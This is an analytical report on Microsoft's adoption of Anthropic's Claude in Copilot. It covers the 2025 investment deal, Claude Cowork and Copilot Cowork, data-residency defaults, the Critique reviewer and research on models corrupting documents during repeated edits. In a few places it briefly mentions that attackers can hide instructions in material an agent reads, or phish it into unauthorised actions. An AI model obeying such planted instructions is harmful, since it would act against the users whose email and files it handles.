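The following Monday, Microsoft turned to the complaints about Excel and PowerPoint, which the first two functions had not dealt with. It introduced Office Agent, which makes complex presentations and spreadsheets from a short written request in Copilot's chat window. Microsoft called this "vibe working", after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. The Information headlined its report "Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems".

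Office Agent creates a new file from a conversation, while Agent Mode works inside a workbook the user already has open. Microsoft added Claude to Agent Mode a little later. According to a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, the company first tested Agent Mode with the public, then let users choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Agent Mode became generally available in Excel for the web in December 2025 and on Windows and Mac in early 2026.

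Microsoft also prepared separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that refine a document over several exchanges in Copilot's chat window. In a notice to administrators on 18 November, Microsoft (2025) offered the agents to licensed users "with Anthropic enabled". Customers who refused Claude therefore could not get the agents, a change from September, when they could still use Researcher with OpenAI's model. Microsoft released the agents in February 2026.

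### The November deal

On the same day, 18 November, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Azure and could contract for further capacity drawing up to one gigawatt of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

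Microsoft also began offering Azure customers three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1, as a preview in Microsoft Foundry, its service for developers building with AI models. That made Claude the only leading model family sold by all three big cloud companies. OpenAI could not do the same because its October agreement with Microsoft still kept its API on Azure.

Each company got something it had lacked. Anthropic needed more computing power than any single supplier was providing, and a month earlier it had agreed to buy "tens of billions" of dollars' worth from Google. Microsoft could now sell Azure customers a model that many of them already wanted. Nvidia gained a foothold with a developer that had relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's hardware. Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to adapt Claude and Nvidia's chips to each other, and the additional capacity was to use Nvidia's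 Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

The investments valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, up from $183 billion in September. Microsoft and Nvidia had committed only to invest "up to" the announced amounts, so they might never pay them in full. The companies did not disclose whether any of the money depended on Anthropic's performance.

### Where the money goes

After November, money moved between the three companies in several directions.

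| Who pays | Who receives | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Shares | Up to $5 billion |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Shares | Up to $10 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Computing on Azure | $30 billion, over an undisclosed period |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Use of Claude in Copilot | Undisclosed in 2025 |
| Azure customers | Microsoft, which shares the proceeds with Anthropic | Use of Claude through Foundry | Depends on use |
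| Microsoft | Nvidia | Chips for its data centres | Undisclosed |

The payments for Copilot began with Lamanna's proposal. Mustafa Suleyman confirmed them in June 2026, telling an interviewer, "We pay a lot of money to Anthropic," according to The Decoder. By that October, the payments were heading for more than $2 billion a year, according to Parekh. At that rate, Microsoft would need about 15 years to pay Anthropic as much for Claude as Anthropic had promised to pay for Azure.

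Critics call such deals circular, much as the FTC staff had described the earlier cloud partnerships. As a simplified example, suppose Microsoft buys $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic spends the $5 billion on Azure, and providing the computing costs Microsoft $3 billion. Microsoft ends up with $3 billion less in cash, shares for which it nominally paid $5 billion, and $5 billion in reported cloud sales. An investor looking only at those sales would think demand for Azure had grown by $5 billion, when Microsoft had supplied the money. In Nvidia's longer circle, Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia.

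The sums limit this criticism. Microsoft's investment could cover at most a sixth of the $30 billion, and Microsoft's and Nvidia's together at most half. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors. If the money comes from customers, the Azure sales reflect real demand for Claude. If it comes from investors, it remains unclear whether they do, particularly since Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's earlier backers, also sell it computing.

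Circular deals are most suspicious when the seller has idle capacity, but Microsoft had too little. In January 2026 Azure's revenue fell slightly short of expectations because the company did not have enough computing to sell. Nadella said on the analyst Ben Thompson's podcast in June that he had refused to sell raw chip capacity to a number of newer AI laboratories, although it would have been "easy money", according to *微软CEO深度访谈*, a report by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He preferred to keep it for business customers, Microsoft's own applications and research. Given this shortage, Microsoft could probably have sold much of Anthropic's share of Azure to somebody else.

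In the same interview, though, Nadella said that a large cloud business could not depend on one model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because the leading laboratories would sooner or later build their own infrastructure. Microsoft faced this risk itself, because in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion.

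Both commitments are part of Microsoft's contract backlog, which is business it has signed but not yet delivered or booked as revenue. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Microsoft could lose part of that backlog and part of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time, and one of Copilot's model suppliers would be in trouble too. These combined risks are a better objection to the deal than the claim that the sales are not real.

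The deal gave Microsoft a weaker position than it had with OpenAI. At Anthropic's $350 billion valuation, $5 billion would buy about 1.4 percent of the company, while Microsoft had just received 27 percent of OpenAI. The published terms included no licence to Claude's weights, no share of Anthropic's revenue and no exclusive right to host or sell its models. Anthropic also remained free to sell its own products to the office workers who used Copilot, and in January 2026 it launched an agent for them.

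## From Claude Cowork to the launch of Copilot Cowork, January to March 2026

Anthropic released its agent Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026. Eight weeks later, on 9 March, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which was built on the same technology. Between the two dates, software companies lost about $1 trillion in market value. The timing only partly supports the many accounts that present Microsoft's launch as its answer to that fall, because most of Microsoft's own loss had other causes and came before the Anthropic release that alarmed investors.

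### What Claude Cowork did

Anthropic explained in *Cowork* (2026) that programmers had begun using Claude Code for work unrelated to programming. Claude Cowork offered much the same agent to people who never type commands. The user gives it access to a folder on the computer and describes a job. Claude plans the steps, carries them out by reading, editing or creating files, and asks before it does anything significant. Anthropic's examples included sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder and turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.

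In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) describes giving Cowork a folder of unfinished blog posts and asking which recent ones were unpublished and nearly ready. Claude found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches of his website to see which had already appeared, and recommended three. One was already online, on a different site. Willison considered Cowork to be Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a ready-made sandbox, an enclosed environment that keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer.

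At first, only Mac users on plans costing $100 or $200 a month could use Claude Cowork. Anthropic opened it to $20 subscribers on 16 January, to business plans on 23 January and to Windows users on 10 February. Anthropic still called the product a research preview. It warned that Claude might delete files if it misunderstood an instruction, and that attackers could hide instructions in material Claude reads on the internet.

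### The reaction inside Microsoft

Within days, Microsoft product leaders were telling colleagues that Claude Cowork looked like a competitor to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to someone who attended the meetings and spoke to The Information. Several worried that it was pulling ahead of Copilot at making Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations. Microsoft had started buying Claude for these tasks four months earlier.

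According to the longer extracts that Parekh quotes from the same article, Microsoft had previewed similar features in various versions of Copilot, but no single Microsoft tool could do everything Claude Cowork did. Claude Cowork could turn a folder of receipts into an expenses workbook, then research a topic and make slides about it, moving between applications as a person would. Someone who gets a finished workbook this way has less reason to pay $30 a month for an assistant inside Excel.

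Several Microsoft divisions quickly began building their own prototypes, some on Claude. In an internal Teams channel named "AI Accelerator", executives discussed competing products that could use either Anthropic's models or OpenAI's, which the article says Microsoft "gets for free". Nadella wrote there that he was testing Clawdbot, an open-source agent that ran on Claude, and encouraged staff to think about similar products.

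Claude Cowork was still an experimental product, and Anthropic advised customers not to use it for sensitive or regulated work. It also ran only on Macs, so Microsoft's product leaders hoped for an advantage on Windows. Anthropic released the Windows version about two weeks after the article appeared.

### Copilot's sales in January

Microsoft was vulnerable to a better rival because few of its customers had bought Copilot. On its 28 January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3.3 percent of its more than 450 million paid Microsoft 365 business seats. Copilot had been on sale for more than two years. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats bring in $5.4 billion a year before discounts.

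Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, noted that Microsoft had never before given the number of paid seats. The figure excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat without the paid licence. Nadella put the number of business chat users at "multiples" of the paid seats, so many more employees had tried some form of Copilot than had a licence for the full product.

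Sales were growing, but Microsoft described the growth in two incompatible ways. On the January call, Nadella said that seat *additions*, the number sold in the quarter, were up more than 160 percent on a year earlier. In March, Judson Althoff wrote in Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* (2026) that the total number of paid *seats* had grown by more than 160 percent. Nadella's version is probably right, since he gave it to investors together with the other results. Both men also reported that the number of customers with more than 35,000 seats had tripled and that daily use had risen tenfold.

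### The fall in software shares

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell legal and business information fell sharply. *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (Reuters, 2026) reports losses of 14 percent for RELX and about 13 percent for Wolters Kluwer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database as well as the news agency, closed nearly 16 percent lower. By Thursday 5 February, the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion since 28 January, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters.

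Investors were worried about how software companies charge. Most, including Microsoft, sell a licence for each user. If an agent lets ten employees do the work of fifteen, the customer can cancel five licences even though it still needs the software. Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan called it "an illogical leap" to suppose that one plug-in would replace every layer of the software large companies depend on, as quoted in Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

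Journalists disagree about which release set off the fall. Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026) attributes it at least partly to the January launch of Claude Cowork. Reuters and Nolan's *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) attribute it to the plug-ins. The evidence favours the plug-ins, since the steepest falls came two trading days after their release and hit companies in the fields they covered. As The Edge Singapore reports, Claude Cowork played a smaller role, having already made investors more nervous.

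Microsoft's share price is further evidence of this. On the morning of 9 March, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* that the shares had fallen more than 14 percent since Claude Cowork appeared in mid-January. They had last closed at $408.96, so they must have stood at roughly $476 to $481 when Claude Cowork came out. They were still at about $482 on 28 January, more than two weeks later, so the fall came after that date.

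Microsoft's shares fell 10 percent the next day, just after the company published its quarterly results and before the plug-ins existed. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* (2026) attributed the fall to capital spending of $37.5 billion in one quarter, cloud growth slightly below what investors had hoped for, and above all the contract backlog. OpenAI, which was still losing money, accounted for 45 percent of that backlog. The day's fall made up about two-thirds of Microsoft's decline between 28 January and 6 March, and more than a third of the trillion dollars that the software index lost.

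The reported figures therefore measure different things. The Microsoft percentages below agree with the daily closing prices in Fund Library's *Microsoft Corporation* (2026).

| Figure | What fell | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 14 percent | Microsoft, since the launch of Claude Cowork | Mid-January to 6 March |
| 10 percent, or $357 billion | Microsoft, after its quarterly results | 29 January |
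| 7 percent, or about $220 billion | Microsoft, in the week after the plug-ins | 30 January to 6 February |
| Nearly 9 percent | Microsoft, in February | 30 January to 27 February |
| About $1 trillion | The whole S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February |

Axios gives no dates for the $220 billion, but the figure matches the fall in Microsoft's closing prices in the first week of February. That fall had more than one likely cause, because the brokerage Stifel dropped its "buy" rating on Microsoft on 4 February and the shares lost 5 percent the next day. The shares fell about 5 percent in all between the release of the plug-ins and the last close before Microsoft's announcement.

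Some analysts did single out Claude Cowork as a danger to Microsoft. A few days after Stifel, Melius Research downgraded the shares too. Its analyst wrote that Anthropic had built Claude Cowork in 10 days, that many people thought it handled Excel better than Copilot did, and that Microsoft might have to give Copilot away to keep up, according to Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a week. What went wrong?*

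### What Microsoft announced on 9 March

Microsoft announced four things on Monday 9 March, under the name "Wave 3 of Microsoft 365 Copilot".

The first was Copilot Cowork. Charles Lamanna, who had proposed buying Claude the previous summer, introduced it in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* as a way for Copilot to "take action, not just chat". In one of his examples, the agent helps a user prepare for a customer meeting by collecting material from email and files, writing a briefing document, making the slides, booking preparation time and drafting an update for the customer. In another, it finds clashes and low-value meetings in the user's calendar, and moves or declines them once the user approves. Only a limited set of customers could try it at that point. Microsoft gave no full price, but told Reuters that the $30 Copilot licence would cover some use and that customers could buy more.

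Secondly, customers in the Frontier early-access program could now use Claude in Copilot's main chat, where until then they had only OpenAI's models.

The third was Agent 365, which costs $15 per user per month from 1 May and lets IT staff see and control all of a company's AI agents. Althoff wrote that Microsoft could now see more than 500,000 agents among its own staff, producing over 65,000 responses a day. That is about one response per agent every eight days, so most of these agents were probably barely used.

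The last product was Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle for $99 per user per month, also available from 1 May. It combines the existing top subscription, E5 ($60), with Copilot ($30), Agent 365 ($15) and the identity and access tools in Entra Suite ($12). Kahn calculated that these cost $117 when bought separately. A company already paying $90 for E5 and Copilot would pay $9 more for the bundle. A company with E5 alone would pay $39 more, and would get Copilot whether or not it wanted it. Companies without Copilot mattered more to Microsoft, since about 97 percent of business seats had no Copilot licence.

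### Spataro's case for the cloud

Anyone with a $20 Claude subscription could already use Claude Cowork, so Microsoft had to explain why a business should wait for its version. Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, called Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool" but objected that it ran on the employee's own computer, where the IT department has less control. Copilot Cowork ran in Microsoft's cloud, inside the customer's tenant. "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug," he told Kahn. He told Reuters that most companies feel "very uncomfortable" with an agent that works only on the device, according to the agency's report in Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Adds Anthropic Models To Copilot* (2026).

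Anthropic's own warnings about deleted files and sensitive data support him on security. Running in the cloud also lets a long task continue after the user closes the laptop. But he exaggerated when he told Kahn that Claude Cowork lacked access to company data in the cloud. Users could link it to outside services from the start, and by March these included Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce, according to VentureBeat (2026). It did lack Work IQ, the Microsoft layer that supplies Copilot with context from a customer's email, files, meetings and chats.

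The cloud doesn't protect an agent from hidden instructions either, because an agent that reads email will read messages from strangers. While promoting Agent 365, Spataro said that "AI agents are as subject to phishing attacks as people are."

He also argued that customers want a product that can switch to whichever model is best, because "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," as he told Kahn. That fairly described Copilot as a whole, but Copilot Cowork worked only with Claude. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, pointed this out the day after the launch, in a passage that Parekh quotes. Microsoft had nevertheless written of its "multi-model advantage" in the post that introduced the product.

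Spataro was franker about the division of labour. Anthropic had shown what such agents could do, he said, and "Microsoft is all about commercialization."

### The wider release, and what stayed with OpenAI

Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork to all Frontier customers on 30 March, according to TheHuman2AI's *Microsoft* (2026). Organisations had to be enrolled in the program and accept Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Customers in the European Union had to switch it on themselves, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. Microsoft named the investment manager Capital Group as a satisfied early user, but the executive it quoted spoke mainly about what the agent "will help us" do.

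On the same day, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, its report-writing agent. Critique uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, with one model drafting the report and a second reviewing it. Microsoft reported a 13.8 percent improvement on a test of research quality. Its chart shows a score of 57.4, against 50.4 for the next best system.

During March 2026, Microsoft switched Anthropic's models on by default for most business customers outside the EU, its EFTA neighbours and the UK, according to TechTouchAsia's *Wave 3 of Microsoft Copilot has arrived* (2026). The change made Claude available alongside OpenAI's models in Researcher, Copilot Studio, Agent Mode in Excel and the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents.

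OpenAI's models still handled everyday chat for customers outside the Frontier program, which probably made up most Copilot use. In January, Nadella had described running OpenAI's models for the Copilots as one of Microsoft's highest-volume workloads. His engineers had raised its throughput by 50 percent, so each answer took a third less computing. Microsoft had no comparable way to make Claude cheaper while Anthropic's suppliers ran it. Only Copilot Cowork depended on Claude alone, and in March it was still a preview.

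### Why Anthropic supplied a competitor

Anthropic had its own agent to sell to the same office workers. Neither company has published the terms on which Anthropic shared the technology, so its motives must partly be inferred. Publicly, Anthropic maintained that it wanted to become the interface through which people use software, not to replace that software, Axios reported. On 24 February it announced that Claude Cowork would connect directly to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, according to the Law Gazette. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters, whose shares had fallen sharply three weeks earlier, took part in the event. Supplying Microsoft was consistent with this approach, though on a larger scale.

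Anthropic's most obvious motive was money. Microsoft was already one of its biggest customers, through GitHub Copilot and the Office features, and agents use far more tokens than chat. If a long task used $5 worth of Claude, the hypothetical price from the earlier example, four such tasks would bring Anthropic as much as a month's $20 subscription, and Microsoft would handle sales and support. Thompson inferred that Microsoft was "surely paying Anthropic a healthy margin", though he did not know the terms either.

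Anthropic also had little to gain by refusing. Microsoft's staff had been discussing OpenAI-based rivals to Claude Cowork since January, so a refusal might only have handed the work to OpenAI. Many of the companies that Spataro described as uncomfortable with a desktop agent would not have bought Claude Cowork anyway, but Anthropic could earn something from them through Microsoft.

The risk for Anthropic was that Microsoft would keep the customers and later replace it as the supplier. Thompson thought Anthropic had some protection because the agent depended on Anthropic's harness as well as its model, so Microsoft could not yet substitute another model without losing what made the product work. That protection did not last long. *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026) reported that Microsoft began offering a choice of models in Copilot Cowork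 on 16 June.

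## How Copilot Cowork works and which parts are Anthropic's

At launch, Anthropic supplied Copilot Cowork's model and harness. Microsoft supplied the customer's data, the Office applications, the servers the agent works on and the controls over it. The companies have described this division only loosely. Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that the product used the same harness as Claude Cowork, including its guardrails. In writing, Microsoft referred more vaguely to "the technology behind Claude Cowork". Neither description makes clear whether Microsoft received Anthropic's code, called a service that Anthropic runs, or rebuilt the harness to the same design.

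Later evidence suggests that the two products are closely related. Customers can upload a plug-in written for Claude, and Microsoft's software converts it automatically, according to *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running record of the agent's releases (ilyagrebnov, 2026).

### A customer meeting, step by step

One of Microsoft's launch examples is preparing for a customer meeting. Microsoft has not published a log of such a task, but its *Application card*, a technical description of the agent, gives the general procedure, from which we can infer the steps.

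An account manager opens the Cowork page in the Copilot app, where everything she sees at this stage is Microsoft's. She types a request or clicks the suggested prompt "Prep for a meeting", which appears in Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. She can also attach files or name the people involved.

Claude then breaks the request into steps. The card lists two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft adds standing instructions, such as to decline inappropriate requests. The agent also has "skills", which are written instructions for one kind of work, such as making a presentation or managing a calendar, and it loads each one only when a step needs it.

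Claude has no information about this customer until the software around it retrieves some. When Claude requests a search, Work IQ supplies emails, meeting records and files through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's permission system limits the search to what the account manager could open herself.

Claude operates Outlook and PowerPoint through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and give its inputs, such as a title and the text for six slides. The harness runs the tool and returns the result or an error message, and Claude decides what to do next. In Microsoft's example, Claude uses a series of these calls to produce a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a slide deck, and to find preparation time in the calendar.

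The account manager can watch each step, send corrections, pause the task or cancel it. If Claude needs an answer from her, the task list shows "Needs user input". Before the agent sends an email, posts a message or schedules a meeting, it stops and shows her a preview to approve. In this example, she would approve the calendar entry and the status email to the customer.

She can also tick "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and that choice lasts until the conversation ends. Microsoft presents approval as a guarantee that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent", but this overstates the protection once she has ticked the box. If she ticked it for sending emails, for example, she has consented to sending them in general and may never see later ones before they go out.

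The finished files go to OneDrive or SharePoint, where colleagues can edit them. Copilot Cowork cannot delete files there, which removes one of the dangers Anthropic warned about in Claude Cowork. It also keeps no memory between conversations, so it won't remember the account manager's preferences when she prepares for next month's meeting unless she saves them as a custom skill.

| Step | Microsoft supplies | Anthropic supplies | Not public |
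|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The app and sign-in | Nothing visible | |
| Plan | Standing instructions | Claude and the harness | How far Microsoft altered the harness |
| Context | Work IQ, Graph and permissions | Claude's choice of what to look for | How much of each file Claude receives |
| Tool calls | Outlook, Excel, PowerPoint and the servers | Claude's choice of tools and inputs | Who wrote the Office skills |
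| Checkpoints and approval | The previews and risk labels | Possibly the pausing mechanism | Whose code stops the agent |
| Saved files | OneDrive and SharePoint | The content Claude wrote | |

IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* describes the division of work differently, with Claude doing the reasoning and Microsoft's own models connecting it to the Office applications. This is probably wrong for the March version, because the card names only Anthropic's models, and connecting a model to Excel needs only ordinary software, not another model. Microsoft added other makers' models in June.

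Microsoft tested whether the agent finished its tasks, chose the right recipients and resisted attempts to trick it into unauthorised actions. The card lists these tests but gives no scores, so customers cannot tell how often the agent fails. In the card, Microsoft advises customers to treat every document as a draft and rules out uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings.

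### Compared with Claude Cowork

In March 2026 the two products shared a model and differed in almost everything an IT department cares about.

| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In a sandbox on the user's computer | In a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud |
| What data it reaches | A local folder the user chooses, and outside services the user links | Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, but no files on the computer |
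| Who administers it | Mainly the user | The customer's Microsoft 365 administrators |
| What it logs | Reportedly nothing in a central record | Actions, under the user's identity |

The claim that Claude Cowork lacks a log is weakly supported, because it comes from Data Science Dojo, which partly repeats Spataro's sales argument. The claim is consistent, though, with Anthropic's advice not to use the preview for regulated work.

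Copilot Cowork's log had a flaw too. The security firm Pragatix objected, IDM reports, that the agent acts as the user and has no identity of its own. If a customer receives a wrong price by email, the log may show that the account manager sent it, whether she wrote it or the agent did. Microsoft also records requests to the agent, so an investigator could look for a matching one, but that takes extra work. When the product went on general sale in June, Microsoft was still preparing to add data loss prevention, a control that stops sensitive material from going where it shouldn't.

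The products have since moved closer together. In March, analysts complained that Copilot Cowork could not operate the user's computer and lacked integrations with other companies' tools, according to Briefly's *M365 Copilot gets its own version of Claude Cowork*. By August, Microsoft had added plug-ins from companies such as Miro and Moody's, and the agent could use websites through the user's Edge browser. The browser feature runs on the user's machine, which has to stay awake, so Spataro's claim that "we actually don't work locally" is no longer true of the whole product.

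Anthropic's own products can now also retrieve information from Microsoft 365. Microsoft acknowledges this on a sales page comparing Copilot with Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, but says that Claude has few ready-made connectors and that users must point it to the information they want.

### Where the data goes

Each Copilot Cowork session runs in an isolated environment that Microsoft manages, according to *Cowork Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a page by the consultancy eGroup. The phrase "inside the customer's tenant" describes this workspace but not the model, which ran elsewhere. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) found that data went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States. OpenAI's models, by contrast, run on Azure.

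Claude can work only on text it receives, so if it summarises a contract for the account manager, the relevant part of the contract has to leave Azure, as does every email it reads for the task. The finished files come back to OneDrive.

Microsoft changed the legal terms for this transfer before it changed the route. Claude first came to Copilot in September 2025 under Anthropic's terms. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) pointed out that Microsoft's data protection terms, audit requirements, service levels and copyright protection did not apply to it. On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, and Microsoft extended its data protection terms and copyright commitment to Claude. Microsoft does not allow the use of customers' data to train the underlying models.

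Once Claude was covered by the normal contract, Microsoft no longer needed a separate agreement from each customer, and it switched the models on by default for most commercial customers. It started in January, earlier than the March date in TechTouchAsia's account, and expected to finish by the end of February. Administrators who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. Berry recommended doing so at once if there was any doubt about compliance. Until June, however, Copilot Cowork did not work without Anthropic's models.

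Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK. Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's promise to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. The boundary does not cover the UK, and Microsoft gave no separate reason for leaving Claude off by default there. Promises about where data stays cannot fully explain these defaults. Microsoft had offered to process Copilot requests inside Australia since late 2025, but Claude was on by default there despite being exempt from that commitment. IDM reports that John Hoy, an Australian governance specialist who tested and admired the agent, warned that "the moment a request routes to Claude, that guarantee falls away".

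Government customers could not turn on Anthropic's models in Copilot. The models lacked certification under FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves the security of cloud services, so Microsoft kept them out of its American government clouds. It also kept them out of other countries' sovereign clouds, without giving a reason. Both exclusions still applied when Berry updated his report in June 2026.

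The European default has been less stable. Microsoft says that in spring 2026 it created a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint and turned it on by default for European tenants created after 25 March. A new German customer could therefore have Claude enabled in Excel, with data leaving the boundary, without ever changing the main Anthropic setting.

On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that processing for EU and EFTA customers, including for Copilot Cowork, would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. He described Claude as off by default for these customers, but within ten days Microsoft planned to turn it on. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) gives the date as 9 December 2026 for every EU and EFTA tenant whose administrator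 has not refused. Constantin (2026) reports the same date for Britain in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

Microsoft has promised the new processing location only for "the end of 2026", so an EU customer could have Claude turned on for up to three weeks before the customer's data stays in Europe.

Anthropic's most capable models remain an exception everywhere. For models such as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days to check for misuse, according to Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover the stored data, and Microsoft leaves these models off unless an administrator opts in. Customers who use them in Copilot do so under terms similar to those of September 2025.

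### Critique, or one maker's model checking another's

Critique, the reviewing feature in Researcher, combines models from two companies in one task, whereas Copilot Cowork began with models from only one. An administrator has to allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Critique, as was the case with Copilot Cowork in its first months.

An OpenAI model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). Claude checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the whole request and whether a precise citation supports each key claim, then produces an improved version. In a related feature, Council, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where the reports agree and differ.

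Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields that the AI search company Perplexity and academic researchers published in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded each report against criteria written for that task. Microsoft ran every task five times and averaged the results. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88 percent, higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity's own research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true lead is probably between 3 and 11 points.

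The comparison with Perplexity does not separate the effect of Critique from the other differences between the two products. Microsoft also took the rivals' scores from February's paper rather than rerunning those systems.

A second comparison, of Researcher with and without Critique, is more useful. Critique added 3.3 points for breadth and depth, 3.0 for presentation and 2.6 for factual accuracy. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which require finding one obscure fact.

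These results are good evidence that a second pass improves a report, at least as judged by GPT-5.2. They don't show that the reviewer should come from a different company. To test that, Microsoft would have needed an OpenAI model to review an OpenAI draft with the same instructions and the same amount of computing, and it reported no such trial. It is reasonable to combine models from different companies, since models trained differently may be less likely to miss the same errors, but Microsoft has not measured how much of the gain comes from that. It also did not publish the cost of the extra pass, which matters because Researcher's users pay a flat fee while Microsoft pays for Claude by the token.

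### What repeated editing does to a document

Critique improves new reports. Office workers also ask agents to edit existing documents, and a team at Microsoft Research found a serious weakness in how models do this. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports tests of 19 models on real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes and music notation.

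Their method needs no human to mark the answers. The researchers ask a model to make an edit, and later give it an instruction that reverses the edit. In one case, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. The researchers score the result from 0 to 100 with software written for each type of document, which ignores harmless changes (200 g of butter becoming 0.2 kg) and penalises real ones (200 g becoming 800 g).

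They chained ten such round trips, for a total of 20 edits. Each edit ran in a new session, much as it would for someone who brought the same file back to Copilot Cowork every week.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
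| GPT 4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, and all 19 models lost half. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98, the researchers' standard for being ready to work unsupervised. Gemini met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80 percent of the damage came from a few large failures, each lowering the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip, rather than from a steady accumulation of small slips. Half of Opus 4.6's runs had no such failure, so an employee who tries the agent on a handful of edits could easily see nothing wrong and start trusting it just before it fails. The better models also tended to alter content rather than delete it, as weaker ones did, and a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing row.

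Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of 10,000, which is perhaps 15 to 20 pages. Without irrelevant files in its input, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. That matters for a product like Work IQ, whose searches will sometimes return the wrong files.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without them, by 6 points on average, even though an agent with tools can change one cell and leave the rest alone. But this harness was basic, and the researchers did not test Claude with it.

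Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the same researchers published after the paper drew attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking. It argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying it. The note includes no measurements of Copilot Cowork or any other commercial system. Sonnet 4.6, which lost a third of the content in the experiment, is one of the two models named in Copilot Cowork's application card.

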